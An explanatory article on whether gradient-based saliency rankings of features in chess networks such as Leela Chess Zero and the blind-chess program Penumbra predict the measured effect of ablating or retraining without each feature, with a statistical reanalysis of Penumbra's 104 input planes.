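# Saliency rankings of features in chess networks, and whether they predict the effect of removing a feature

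## What a saliency score is, and what it means to remove a feature

A saliency score estimates how strongly one feature of a neural network influences the network's output. A feature here is anything the network can use, either a piece of information in its input or something that arose inside it during training. The scores take little compute, because one backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives the rate of change of an output with respect to every feature. To measure what the features do, a researcher has to remove them one at a time and run the network again for each.

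Experiments can test whether a feature's saliency score agrees with the measured effect of removing it. Chess is a good domain for these tests because positions are exactly specified, their features have names, and games give an independent measure of playing strength. Clark (2021), in *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, made the comparison for Penumbra, a program for a chess variant with hidden pieces, by scoring its 104 input features and then retraining the network without each one. The result of any such study depends on which score the researcher chooses, how they remove the feature, and what they then measure.

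### From a position to a move

Most neural chess programs follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its input as 119 planes, each an 8 by 8 grid with one number per square. Twelve planes show the pieces, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Two more record repetitions of the position. The input includes these 14 planes for each of the last eight positions, making 112. The remaining seven planes hold the player's colour, the castling rights, the move count and the number of moves without progress. The designers chose all of these planes, and training produced any other features the network uses.

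The network computes a policy and a value from the planes. The policy gives a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, with illegal moves set to zero and the rest rescaled. The value is one number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same design, differs slightly. Its network outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, along with an estimate of how many moves are left, according to Poupart's *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024).

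A program could play the move with the highest policy probability, but it normally runs a Monte Carlo tree search first. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages of the moves that led there. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) likens the policy to a "first glance" at the board, which sets the order in which the search considers moves. After the simulations (800 per move in AlphaZero's training), the program chooses a move based on visit counts, and in serious play it takes the most visited one. Training then moves the policy towards the visit counts and the value towards the game's actual result.

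If removing a feature makes the network's policy worse, the program may still find the same move, provided that the search visits it often enough. Researchers who want to understand the network itself therefore usually switch the search off. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Their version of Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word. Its 15 layers contain 360 attention heads, components that carry information from one square to another.

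### One position, five kinds of feature

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a position in which White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7. Without search, Leela's policy assigned a probability of 28.8% to the mate, 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7, and 26.1% to a third move.

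The coarsest features of this position are input planes, such as the grid that marks all of White's pawns. A finer feature is a single piece, such as the white pawn on g2 in front of the king, which is one entry in that grid. Both kinds of feature are in the network's input before it computes anything.

King safety is a different kind of feature, a concept that depends on the king, the pawns around it and the enemy pieces within reach. No plane in AlphaZero's input represents it, so a researcher who believes that the network uses it has to look for it in the internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. An attention head is a physical part of the network, and what it does is also learned in training. Jenner and colleagues identified 27 heads in their Leela network whose attention follows the moves of a bishop. Such a head could pass information about the bishop on d3 to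 the square h7.

A sparse feature is a direction in the activations that a researcher finds by training an auxiliary model to describe them with only a few active units at a time. Lin and colleagues allowed 30 active units per square, out of 16,384 in each auxiliary layer. In their sample, one unit in the earliest layer was active on every square holding one of the player's own pawns and on no others.

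The same fact about the position can therefore appear at several levels, and Lin and colleagues removed it at two of them. Taking the g2 pawn off the board raised the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but setting the own-pawn unit on g2 to zero raised it to 90.6%. The similar results suggest that most of the pawn's effect on the policy here passes through that one unit, though this is a single position that the researchers picked for close study. Zeroing the whole plane of white pawns would have been much cruder, because it would also have removed the pawn on f6 that makes the rival capture on g7 possible.

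The network depended heavily on the g2 pawn but played better without it. A large removal effect shows that a feature influences the network's play, but that influence can be harmful.

### Three scores and the arithmetic between them

In the formulas below, *a* is the activation of a feature and *y* is the output of interest, such as the probability of one move. The gradient score is dy/da, the rate at which *y* changes for small changes in *a*. Its sign often varies between positions, so researchers who want one number per feature commonly average its absolute value across positions. Gradient times activation is a · dy/da. To compute a perturbation score, the researcher changes the activation from *a* to another value a′, runs the network again and records y(a) − y(a′).

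Gradient times activation has a direct link to removal. Suppose the researcher sets the feature to zero. If the output followed a straight line from *a* down to zero, with the slope it has at *a*, the new output would be

y(0) ≈ y(a) − a · dy/da,

and the loss from removal, y(a) − y(0), would be a · dy/da. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) derives its score for activations in just this way, and takes the absolute value at the end because it is after the size of the change. The bare gradient lacks the factor *a*, so it measures sensitivity and makes no estimate of what removal would cost.

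The approximation can be badly wrong. Take *y* = *a*² at *a* = 3. The gradient is 2*a* = 6, so gradient times activation gives 18, but setting *a* to zero lowers the output by only 9, from 9 to 0. The estimate is twice the true effect because the slope shrinks as *a* falls to zero. Subtracting the next term of the Taylor series, half the second derivative times *a*², removes the excess 9 and gives the exact answer. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which estimates the effect of replacing a unit by a constant, notes that a second-order estimate is exact whenever the loss is quadratic in the activations. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) states the general relation as a theorem. Gradient times input is the first-order term measured against a baseline of zero, while setting one input to zero captures that term and all the higher-order terms in the same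 input.

If the function is linear, the saliency score equals the effect of removing the feature. Silver and colleagues describe the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish, which evaluated quiet positions by a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as mobility, pawn structure and king safety. In a weighted sum, the gradient for a feature is its weight, and setting the feature to zero lowers the evaluation by exactly its weight times its value. The score can differ from the removal's effect on the evaluation only if the function is nonlinear, and deep networks are highly nonlinear.

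Saturation produces the opposite error from the one in the squared example. When a move's raw score changes slightly, its probability *p* changes at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. A feature that contributes equally to the raw score in both cases therefore receives a gradient about 25 times smaller at 99%, although removing it might still greatly reduce the move's probability. One response, integrated gradients, sums gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

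Gradient times activation is 0 on any square where a binary input plane holds 0, whatever the gradient. An empty square in front of a king therefore scores 0 in the pawn plane, even though it can matter as much as a pawn there.

The size of the error depends on the network. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested the first-order estimate in a small language model by shrinking the internal activation of one token at one layer and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the answer. The median result stayed within about 10% of the prediction. That is encouraging, but the test covered eight worked maths problems and only the quarter of token-and-layer pairs with the largest effects.

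The evidence for Leela is a correlation. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A value of 1 means that they rise together perfectly, −1 means that one falls as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The coefficient does not measure how steep the line is, so an estimate that is always double the true effect still correlates perfectly with it.

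Lin and colleagues took ten random sparse features in each of 100 positions, scaled each feature's contribution up and down, and measured how the scaling correlated with the probability of Leela's preferred move. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.96, and they concluded that ablation to zero falls in a nearly linear range. This is only limited support for gradient scores, because a high correlation doesn't rule out a large error. For *a* between 0 and 3, y = a² has a correlation of 0.97 with *a*, yet the gradient estimate is twice the true effect of setting *a* to zero. Over the wider range they tested, the correlation for this curve would be only about 0.89, so most of the features they sampled are probably closer to linear than y = a².

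### Ways of taking a feature away

Ablation means removing a feature from a trained network without retraining it. Something has to replace the feature, and the choice of replacement matters.

Researchers usually remove a feature by setting it to zero. Zero is a natural "off" value for a unit that is inactive on most inputs, but it may carry information in an input plane. A castling plane filled with zeros means that the player has lost the right to castle, so zeroing the plane can change the position the network is given. Mean ablation replaces the feature with its average over many positions. This removes the information that distinguishes one position from another and keeps the general level, but in a yes-or-no plane it produces a value such as 0.4, which no real position contains. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods in networks that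 classify small photographs and found zeroing significantly less damaging. It also warns that any replacement value far outside a unit's normal range can severely reduce performance by itself, whatever information the unit carried.

A researcher can also replace the feature's value with its value from another position, as Jenner and colleagues did when they patched activations in Leela from a slightly altered board. The substitute is then at least a value that the network really produces, but patching measures only the effect of the feature's change between the two positions. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares the two methods in the simple case where a feature adds to the output with a fixed weight β. Ablation to zero changes the output by −β times the feature's value in the position under study, while patching changes it by β times the difference in the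 feature's value between the two positions. If β is 2 and the feature has the value 3 on both boards, ablation lowers the output by 6 and patching leaves it unchanged. A feature that records White's pawns would therefore look useless in a patching experiment where the boards differ only by a black knight.

In the retraining test, the researcher trains a new network without the feature and compares its performance with that of a network trained on all the features. This shows whether a network can learn to do without the feature, whereas ablation shows whether a particular trained network uses it.

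Blanking a feature in a trained network can have a different effect from training a network without it. AlphaZero's input, for example, includes repetition planes that record how often the position has occurred. If a trained network relies on those planes, blanking them would do harm. But the input also contains the last eight positions, so a network trained without the planes could learn to spot recent repetitions by comparing boards, and would miss only the older ones. This is an example of redundancy, where several features carry the same or nearly the same information. Clark notes that some of Penumbra's features are near-duplicates, and that removing one may only make the network depend more on the other.

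Ablating features one at a time can also miss the importance of redundant features. Suppose an output equals a + b, capped at 1, and both features equal 1. The gradient for each is zero, and removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. Removing both reduces it to 0.

Researchers can measure the effect of removing an input plane by retraining the network without it. They cannot withhold a concept or a sparse feature in this way, because it does not exist until training produces it. They can train a network with one fewer attention head, but another head may learn the function the missing one would have had. The evidence for learned features therefore comes mostly from ablation and patching.

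### What "dependence" can mean

The most local measure of the effect of removing a feature is the change in the probability of one move in one position, as with the queen capture in Lin and colleagues' example. Jenner and colleagues report the change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which, unlike probability, does not level off near certainty. A drop of 1.88 in log-odds takes a move from 50% to 13%, but it takes a move from 99% only to about 94%, so the network would still choose it.

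Move-prediction accuracy measures how often the network's top move matches a reference move, either the move a player made or the solution to a puzzle. Small changes in probability don't affect accuracy unless they change the top move. Accuracy also treats a harmless mistake the same as one that loses the queen.

Elo is a rating computed from game results. A player's expected score against an opponent is a logistic function of their rating difference. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64% and a 400-point lead to 91%. Elo comes closest to what most people mean by playing strength, but it depends on the conditions under which the games are played. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) had Leela's policy play on Lichess without search, and its rating was 2306 in bullet games and 2099 in the slower blitz games. Jenner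 and colleagues put the same network's Lichess rating above 2600.

These measures can give opposite results. Sandmann and colleagues read out a policy after each of Leela's layers, which amounts to ablating everything the later layers add. Removing just the last layer reduced the Elo rating in their internal tournament from 2268 to 1670. But they also collected 8,648 puzzles that the complete network got wrong and would have solved if it had stopped at some earlier layer.

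Much of Penumbra's strength comes from outside the policy that saliency scores describe. It rated 1747 with its full search and 1376 when it played straight from the policy. Small effects are also hard to detect in Elo. When Clark disabled the part of the program that recognises some forced wins, its rating fell from 1747 to 1739, and the difference was not statistically significant even with 1,000 games against each opponent. Clark's retraining test measured accuracy, while Jenner and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used the probabilities of individual moves, so the sizes of their removal effects are not in the same unit.

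## How Penumbra ranked its 104 input features

Penumbra plays reconnaissance blind chess, a variant in which the opponent's pieces are hidden, so its input planes describe what a player can infer about the board. Clark designed all 104 planes by hand.

### A chess game with hidden pieces

Staff at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (JHU/APL) invented the game in 2016, according to JHU/APL's *Interview with Winner Gregory Clark*. Pieces move as they do in chess. Under JHU/APL's *Game Rules*, a player begins each turn by choosing a 3 by 3 region of the board to view, and the opponent does not learn which region it was. After a capture, neither player learns what kind of opposing piece was involved. Nobody announces check, so a player may not know that their king is under attack. Capturing the king wins the game.

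The number of positions consistent with what a player has seen can grow quickly. In 98,000 recorded games, Clark found that this number peaked at a median of 4,869, and that players tended to win less often as it rose. In one tournament game, Penumbra moved its queen to g8, deep in Black's territory. Black looked at the wrong part of the board, could only narrow the queen's location to 25 squares, and lost the king on the next turn.

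Penumbra won the 2020 competition, which had 34 entrants. An earlier version won fewer games than a random player in the 2019 tournament because a bug made it choose the last legal action at every step of its simulated games. JHU/APL's *NeurIPS 2021 Tournament* lists Penumbra in third place, with 823 wins and 197 losses.

### From many possible positions to 104 planes

A network needs an input of fixed size, but the number of possible positions changes from turn to turn. Penumbra keeps track of all of them, draws up to 128 at random, and compresses these into what Clark calls a synopsis. The synopsis has 104 planes of 64 bits each, or 6,656 bits in total. Behind each bit is a yes-or-no question *g* about a single position, such as whether an opposing knight stands on c6. Penumbra answers the question for every sampled position and combines the answers in one of two ways:

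definitely: g(x₁) AND g(x₂) AND … AND g(xₙ)

possibly: g(x₁) OR g(x₂) OR … OR g(xₙ)

Suppose Black has just made its first move, and White has narrowed it down to three possibilities: the knight on b8 went to c6 or a6, or the pawn on e7 went to e5. The bits for opposing knights would then be as follows.

| Square | Knight to c6 | Knight to a6 | Pawn to e5 | Definitely (AND) | Possibly (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
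| a6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "possibly" plane contains four knights, although Black has only two. It no longer records that a6, b8 and c6 are alternative squares for the same knight. Other planes represent moves instead of locations. The plane for squares that opposing knights can definitely attack would have a 1 on f6, because the knight on g8 can reach that square in all three positions.

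Random sampling introduces further errors. In a game Clark uses as an example, Black's pieces had 238 possible arrangements, and the sample of 128 missed the true one, so the plane of possible opposing pawns omitted a pawn on h4. Leaving positions out can only remove 1s from an OR plane and add 1s to an AND plane, so a small sample can make the "possibly" planes mark too few squares and the "definitely" planes mark too many.

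Each of Penumbra's training examples takes up less than a kilobyte. Clark contrasts this with an earlier program that gave its network the 100 most likely positions and needed 3.5 megabytes per example. The network in *Supervised and Reinforcement Learning from Observations in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2022) instead receives the player's last 20 observations as 1,800 planes and must learn to infer the hidden pieces from them. Penumbra does much of this inference before its network runs. Many of its planes are therefore combinations or restatements of other planes, which makes their individual scores harder to interpret.

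The network resembles AlphaZero's. It is convolutional, so it passes small filters across the board and applies the same weights at every square. Its main body has ten blocks, each with two layers of 3 by 3 filters, and feeds 14 groups of outputs, which Clark calls headsets. Each headset has its own policy and value. One headset learned from all the recorded games, one from games by the highest-rated players and one from games by humans, while the other 11 each learned to imitate a particular program. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned from self-play, the network learned only from recorded games. Its policy covers both sensing and moving actions, and the headset for the highest-rated players predicted 43.1% of the recorded actions in validation games.

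### Averaging gradients over examples and over training

Raw gradients are often noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) showed that the gradient for a pixel can differ sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They proposed averaging the gradients from many copies of an image, each with different random noise added.

Clark thought neither this method nor integrated gradients could be applied directly to a synopsis, because its inputs are discrete. Adding noise to a bit might turn a 0 into 0.13, and integrated gradients moves from an empty board to the actual one through fractional values, such as 0.5 for a knight on a square. The network was not trained on such values, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it plays. The same objection applies to some extent to plain gradients, since a bit can only flip between 0 and 1.

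Clark's alternative leaves the inputs as they are and averages over test examples and over the course of training. Let x(n, j, s) be the bit for plane *j* and square *s* in test example *n*, and let *L* be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In symbols, per-batch saliency (PBS) is

PBS(j) = average of |∂L/∂x(n, j, s)| over all squares, all examples in a random test batch, and all the batches sampled during training.

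Per-bit saliency (PbS) can also separate the bits by their value *v*, which is 0 or 1:

PbS(j, v) = average of |∂L/∂x(n, j, s)| over only those bits for which x(n, j, s) = v.

The "action" versions of both scores use the output of the action policy instead of *L*, so they depend only on the network's own output. The loss versions also depend on what the player did in the recorded game, because the loss compares the network's prediction with that action.

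The scores are averaged over all of training, so they partly reflect early networks whose weights were still close to random. A plane's average influence during training may therefore differ from its influence on the finished program.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of the gradient. Suppose one bit has a gradient of 2 in every position, while another has 2 in half the positions and −2 in the other half. Both score 2, although the first always pushes the output up and the second pushes it up as often as down. Even so, Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, possibly because a bright pixel can count for or against the same object depending on the background.

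Noise doesn't cancel in Penumbra's scores because they average the absolute values of gradients. If a plane's gradients follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, their average is zero, but the average of their absolute values is about 0.8σ. SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, so random fluctuations shrink as the number of samples grows, whereas in Penumbra's scores they remain however many examples the average includes.

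### The ranking

Clark ranked the planes by action PbS averaged over five training runs, with ranks starting at 0. The table lists a selection, with separate scores for 0s and 1s and the loss PbS in the last column.

| Rank | Plane | Action PbS | On 0s | On 1s | Loss PBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stage of the turn (sense or move) | 3.14 | 2.82 | 3.45 | 7.80 |
| 1 | Last opposing capture | 2.83 | 2.82 | 6.51 | 8.04 |
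| 2 | Possibly safe opposing king | 2.06 | 2.01 | 3.38 | 6.04 |
| 3 | Possibly opposing bishops near king | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.41 | 5.23 |
| 4 | Possibly opposing knights near king | 1.72 | 1.72 | 2.77 | 5.13 |
| 8 | Not own piece | 1.43 | 2.66 | 1.13 | 5.40 |
| 11 | All own pieces | 1.36 | 1.09 | 2.47 | 5.26 |
| 32 | Own queens | 0.87 | 0.85 | 2.24 | 3.28 |
| 33 | South side (constant) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 3.24 |
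| 61 | Light squares (constant) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 3.03 |
| 67 | Possibly opposing knights | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 2.97 |
| 103 | Possibly attackable by opposing rooks | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 2.10 |

The top two features make sense given the rules. A policy that covers both sensing and moving needs an input showing which comes next. The last opposing capture marks a square where an enemy piece has just arrived, which is one of the few certain facts about the opponent's hidden pieces. The two features swap places if the ranking uses the loss.

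The scores below them fall quickly and then flatten out. Only 19 planes score 1.00 or more, and the 29 planes from rank 33 to rank 61 are all within 0.08 of each other. The published averages have no error bars, so the exact order of those 29 planes means little.

The network may still use the information in a low-ranked plane. The possible locations of opposing knights rank only 67th, and the squares a knight's move from the player's own king rank 78th. But the plane that appears to combine the two, possible opposing knights near the king, ranks 4th, with more than twice the score of either. An enemy knight on one of those squares could capture the king and end the game. Because the input already includes this combination, the network has less need to compute it from the two separate planes.

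A plane's single score can obscure a large difference between its 0s and its 1s. For the last opposing capture, the average is 2.82 on squares with a 0 and 6.51 on squares with a 1, but the overall score is 2.83 because at most one of the 64 squares can hold a 1. The same happens with the plane of the player's own queens. With one queen on the board, 63 squares at 0.85 and one at 2.24 average to 0.87, the score in the table. Ranked by its 1s alone, this plane would rise from rank 32 to rank 9.

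The network is sensitive to changes on squares where the player has a piece, whether a plane marks those squares with 1s or 0s. The planes "all own pieces" and "not own piece" appear to be exact opposites, each with a 1 wherever the other has a 0. The first scores 2.47 on its 1s, and the second scores 2.66 on its 0s, which are the same squares. A higher score on 1s therefore doesn't always mean that the network reacts more strongly to the presence of something than to its absence. The two planes are also redundant, yet both rank among the top 12.

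### Ten planes that never change

Each of the first ten planes is the same in every position. They mark the four halves of the board (east, west, south and north), the first and eighth ranks, the a-file and the h-file, and the dark and light squares. They rank between 33 and 61, with scores from 0.78 to 0.86. Of the 94 planes that vary, 42, including those for the possible locations of opposing knights, bishops and rooks, rank below all ten constant planes.

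Clark included the constant planes because convolutions have difficulty working out where on the board a pattern occurs. A filter applies the same weights everywhere, so it responds to a pattern the same way wherever it occurs, but a pawn one step from promotion is worth more than a pawn in the middle of the board. In *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the difficulty with a very simple task: given a pair of coordinates, a network had to mark the matching pixel. The best ordinary convolutional network reached 86% accuracy on coordinates it had not seen, after more than an hour of training. A much smaller network with extra input channels holding each pixel's coordinates reached 100% in 10 to 20 seconds.

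Later work suggests that the planes may be less necessary than this implies. Convolutional networks usually surround their input with a border of zeros, and *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) traced much of a network's position information to that border. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the effect and found that position information can help or hurt, depending on the task. Each 3 by 3 layer carries information one square further from the edge. If Penumbra pads its board with zeros, its 20 layers are more than enough to carry that information across all eight ranks and files, and the network could compute at least some of the constant planes itself.

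These planes never change, so their gradients measure how the output would respond to a change that never occurs. The south-side plane's score of 0.86 can still reflect a real use of the plane, but it cannot mean that the plane helps the network tell one position from another. For an example of such a use, suppose that part of the output is w · r · p, where *r* marks the southern half of the board, *p* marks a rook and *w* is a weight. The rook then counts only in the south, and the gradient for *r* is w · p, which is nonzero wherever there is a rook.

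Some of the score, however, probably has nothing to do with use. Ignoring neighbouring squares for simplicity, each unit *k* in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the planes, z(k) = Σ w(k, j) · x(j) + b(k), and the chain rule gives

∂y/∂x(j) = Σ w(k, j) · ∂y/∂z(k), summed over the units *k*.

The second factor, the sensitivity of the output to the first layer's units, is the same for all 104 planes, so their scores differ only because of their weights. Anything that makes the rest of the network more sensitive raises all the scores together. Networks start training with small random weights, so a plane normally has a score above zero even if the network never learns to use it.

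The split scores of the constant planes fit this explanation. Their 1s are always on the same squares, so the split compares different parts of the board. The south-side plane scores 0.94 on the southern half and 0.78 on the northern half, and the north-side plane scores nearly the same, 0.89 and 0.75. Both seem to reflect a general sensitivity to the southern half. The a-file plane scores 0.53 on the a-file and 0.81 elsewhere. Most edge squares fall under only six positions of a 3 by 3 filter, compared with nine for interior squares, which could explain much of that gap.

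The constant planes therefore serve as a baseline for the others. If a varying plane scores 0.77, that score alone is no reason to think it influences the policy more than a plane with no information about the position. The baseline is only rough because the network may use the constant planes to locate pieces, so a plane of random bits would have been a cleaner control.

Clark also used one of the constant planes, the dark squares, to compare the 14 headsets in a single training run. The headset that imitates a program called Genetic had large gradients with respect to the loss. He took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the headset had learned its training games at the expense of predicting new ones. The inference is reasonable for a standard policy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the recorded action. The gradient of this loss with respect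 to that action's raw score is −(1 − *p*), so its size is 0.01 when *p* is 99% and 0.99 when *p* is 1%. An overfitted headset is often confident and wrong on test games, so its loss gradients there are large for every plane, including one that never changes.

The training schedule also makes overfitting plausible. Clark gave the Genetic headset a training weight of 8 for 2.3 million training actions, and the headset for the highest-rated players a weight of 13 for 16 million. Genetic therefore had about four times as much training per action as that headset, and more than any other. A gap between its accuracy on training games and on validation games would be more direct evidence of overfitting, since large loss gradients can also occur in a headset whose outputs are more sensitive to the input.

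## Retraining Penumbra without each feature

To check his saliency scores, Clark trained Penumbra's network 104 more times, leaving out a different input plane each time. He took the method from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a study of image classifiers. Without retraining, the unfamiliar value that replaces a feature can itself lower accuracy. In the image experiments, accuracy fell far more without retraining than with it.

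Clark reports the average change in the accuracy of the network's policies when each plane is removed, presumably across all 14 headsets. With every plane in place, the headsets' accuracies average 38%. A change of −0.30 percentage points means that the network made three fewer correct predictions in every 1,000 without the plane. If saliency scores identify the planes the network needs, planes with high scores should have negative changes.

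### The 104 results

Accuracy fell in 42 of the retrainings, rose in 59 and stayed the same in three. The changes ranged from −0.30 to +0.31 points, with an average of +0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The table lists the five largest falls and the five largest rises, with each plane's rank by action saliency (0 is the highest and 103 the lowest).

| Plane removed | Saliency rank | Change in accuracy (points) |
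|---|---|---|
| Previous definitely not opposing pieces | 28 | −0.30 |
| Not own piece | 8 | −0.29 |
| Possibly doubly attackable | 71 | −0.26 |
| Stage of the turn (sense or move) | 0 | −0.19 |
| Definitely attackable by opposing rooks | 83 | −0.19 |
| East side (constant) | 34 | +0.27 |
| North side (constant) | 44 | +0.27 |
| Possibly attackable by opposing pawns | 62 | +0.30 |
| Definitely opposing rooks near king | 49 | +0.31 |
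| Own king's knight-neighbours | 78 | +0.31 |

Only two of the five largest drops in accuracy came from removing planes ranked in the top ten by saliency. Removing "possibly doubly attackable", which ranks 71st, reduced accuracy more than removing the top-ranked plane.

The small loss for that top plane is surprising. Without information about whether a sense or a move came next, the network would have to divide its probability between the two, which should reduce accuracy by far more than 0.19 points. Either the other 103 planes largely reveal the stage, or accuracy is calculated using only the actions that are legal at that stage. The first is plausible, because a player who has just sensed knows the contents of a 3 by 3 block of squares, and another plane marks the known squares.

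The rises are harder to explain as real effects. The network could work out everything in the plane for the squares a knight's move from the player's own king from the plane for the king's location. An unnecessary plane might slow training slightly or encourage overfitting, but it's unclear why this one would do more harm than almost any other.

Chance could produce results like these. If all 104 changes were random draws from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the lowest would typically be about −0.30 and the highest about +0.37. The actual lowest and highest changes are −0.30 and +0.31.

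The surplus of rises over falls may also come from random error in the full network's accuracy, which is the baseline for every change. If the full network happened to train slightly badly, all 104 changes would be too high by the same amount. Clark's published accuracies for the full network are averages over five training runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.13 points, a five-run average has a typical error of 0.06 points, twice the average change of +0.03. Lowering every change by 0.035 points would leave 52 falls and 52 rises. A shared error doesn't affect the correlation with saliency, but it makes the sign of a small change very weak evidence of whether removing the feature helped or hurt accuracy.

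### What a correlation of −0.21 means

Clark found a correlation of −0.208 between the removal effects and the saliency scores based on the loss, and −0.206 for those based on the action policy. The correlations are negative because removing planes with higher scores tended to lower accuracy more, as expected. He describes the relationship as slight.

The square of the correlation, −0.208, is 0.043, so a straight-line relationship with saliency accounts for about 4% of the variance in the removal effects. The best-fitting line for the action scores falls by 0.07 points of accuracy for each unit of saliency, or only 0.18 points from the least salient plane (0.51) to the most salient (3.14).

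With 104 planes, the correlation itself is uncertain. The standard method for a 95% interval transforms the correlation *r* with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and transforms the two results back:

artanh(0.208) = 0.211, and 1.96/√101 = 0.195

tanh(0.211 − 0.195) = 0.02, and tanh(0.211 + 0.195) = 0.39

The interval runs from about −0.39 to −0.02. It just excludes zero, so there is some evidence of a relationship, but the relationship could be anywhere from negligible to moderate. The second correlation adds little evidence because it uses the same 104 removal effects and the two kinds of score rank the planes similarly.

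The relationship also comes mostly from a few top-ranked planes. Without the two most salient planes (the stage of the turn and the last opposing capture), the correlation calculated from the values in Clark's tables is only −0.11 for the action scores. The pattern is clearer when the planes are grouped.

| Saliency rank | Planes | Average change (points) | Planes whose removal lowered accuracy |
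|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 10 | −0.06 | 8 |
| 10–19 | 10 | +0.05 | 3 |
| 20–93 | 74 | +0.05 | 27 |
| 94–103 | 10 | +0.01 | 4 |

Removing one of the ten most salient planes usually lowered accuracy. Among the other 94 planes, saliency had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (+0.02). Average accuracy was no lower after removing a plane from the second ten than after removing one from the middle of the ranking, and it was slightly lower than either after removing one of the ten least salient.

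The correlation of +0.02 among these 94 planes is hard to interpret because they all score between 0.51 and 1.40, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Even if the line for the whole set applied equally well to them, their correlation would be only about −0.08, and 94 planes are too few to distinguish that from +0.02. The data are consistent with either a weak relationship throughout the ranking or one that exists only at the top.

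### How much of the spread is noise

Clark gives two explanations for the low correlation: noise in training and closely related features. Noise is easier to check because some planes come in pairs that appear to carry identical information. For example, the west-side plane has a 1 wherever the east-side plane has a 0, so a network with either one can easily compute the other. Apart from noise, removing either member of a pair should have nearly the same effect.

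| Pair | Change without the first | Change without the second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| East side, west side | +0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| North side, south side | +0.27 | −0.08 | 0.35 |
| Dark squares, light squares | +0.21 | +0.01 | 0.20 |
| All own pieces, not own piece | −0.01 | −0.29 | 0.28 |

In all four pairs, the two results differ by more than about 0.15, the average difference between two values drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.13. The results for planes with the same information therefore differ at least as much as the results for unrelated planes.

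The differences also give an estimate of the noise. If both members of a pair have the same real effect, the variance of the noise is half the average squared difference, or 0.039. The variance of all 104 removal effects is only 0.018. Noise can't have more variance than the results that contain it, so these four pairs must be further apart than usual by chance. An estimate from four pairs is imprecise, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the noise begins at about 0.12. Even at that lower limit, noise would account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the removal effects.

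The ten constant planes support the same conclusion. Most of the information in each one is also available from the others, yet the effects of removing a single plane range from −0.08 to +0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.14, about the same as for the full set.

The noise probably comes from training rather than measurement. The validation games contain more than a million actions for the largest headsets and tens or hundreds of thousands for the smallest. If Clark used all of them, sampling error would shift the average accuracy by only about 0.02 points. In training, the network starts with random weights, sees the examples in a random order, and receives synopses built from random samples of the possible positions. Clark also updated one headset at a time, and lists a single learning rate with no schedule for lowering it. If he kept the rate constant, the weights would still have been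 shifting with each batch when training stopped.

Clark trained the full network five times but published only the averages. The spread of its accuracy over those runs would measure the noise directly, which would be better than these estimates because it requires no assumptions about pairs of planes.

Noise in the removal effects weakens their correlation with saliency. Suppose that each measured effect *R* is the sum of a real effect *T* and an error *E* that has nothing to do with the saliency score *S*. The error adds nothing to the covariance between *S* and *R*, but it increases the spread of *R*, and the correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads. This gives

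correlation(S, R) = correlation(S, T) × √(variance of T / variance of R).

If a quarter of the variance in the removal effects were real, an observed correlation of 0.21 (ignoring the sign) would reflect a real correlation of about 0.42, which is 0.21 divided by the square root of a quarter. The real correlation would be 0.29 if half the variance were real, and 0.66 if only a tenth were. The lower limit from the pairs suggests that at most about a fifth is real, so a quarter is, if anything, too high.

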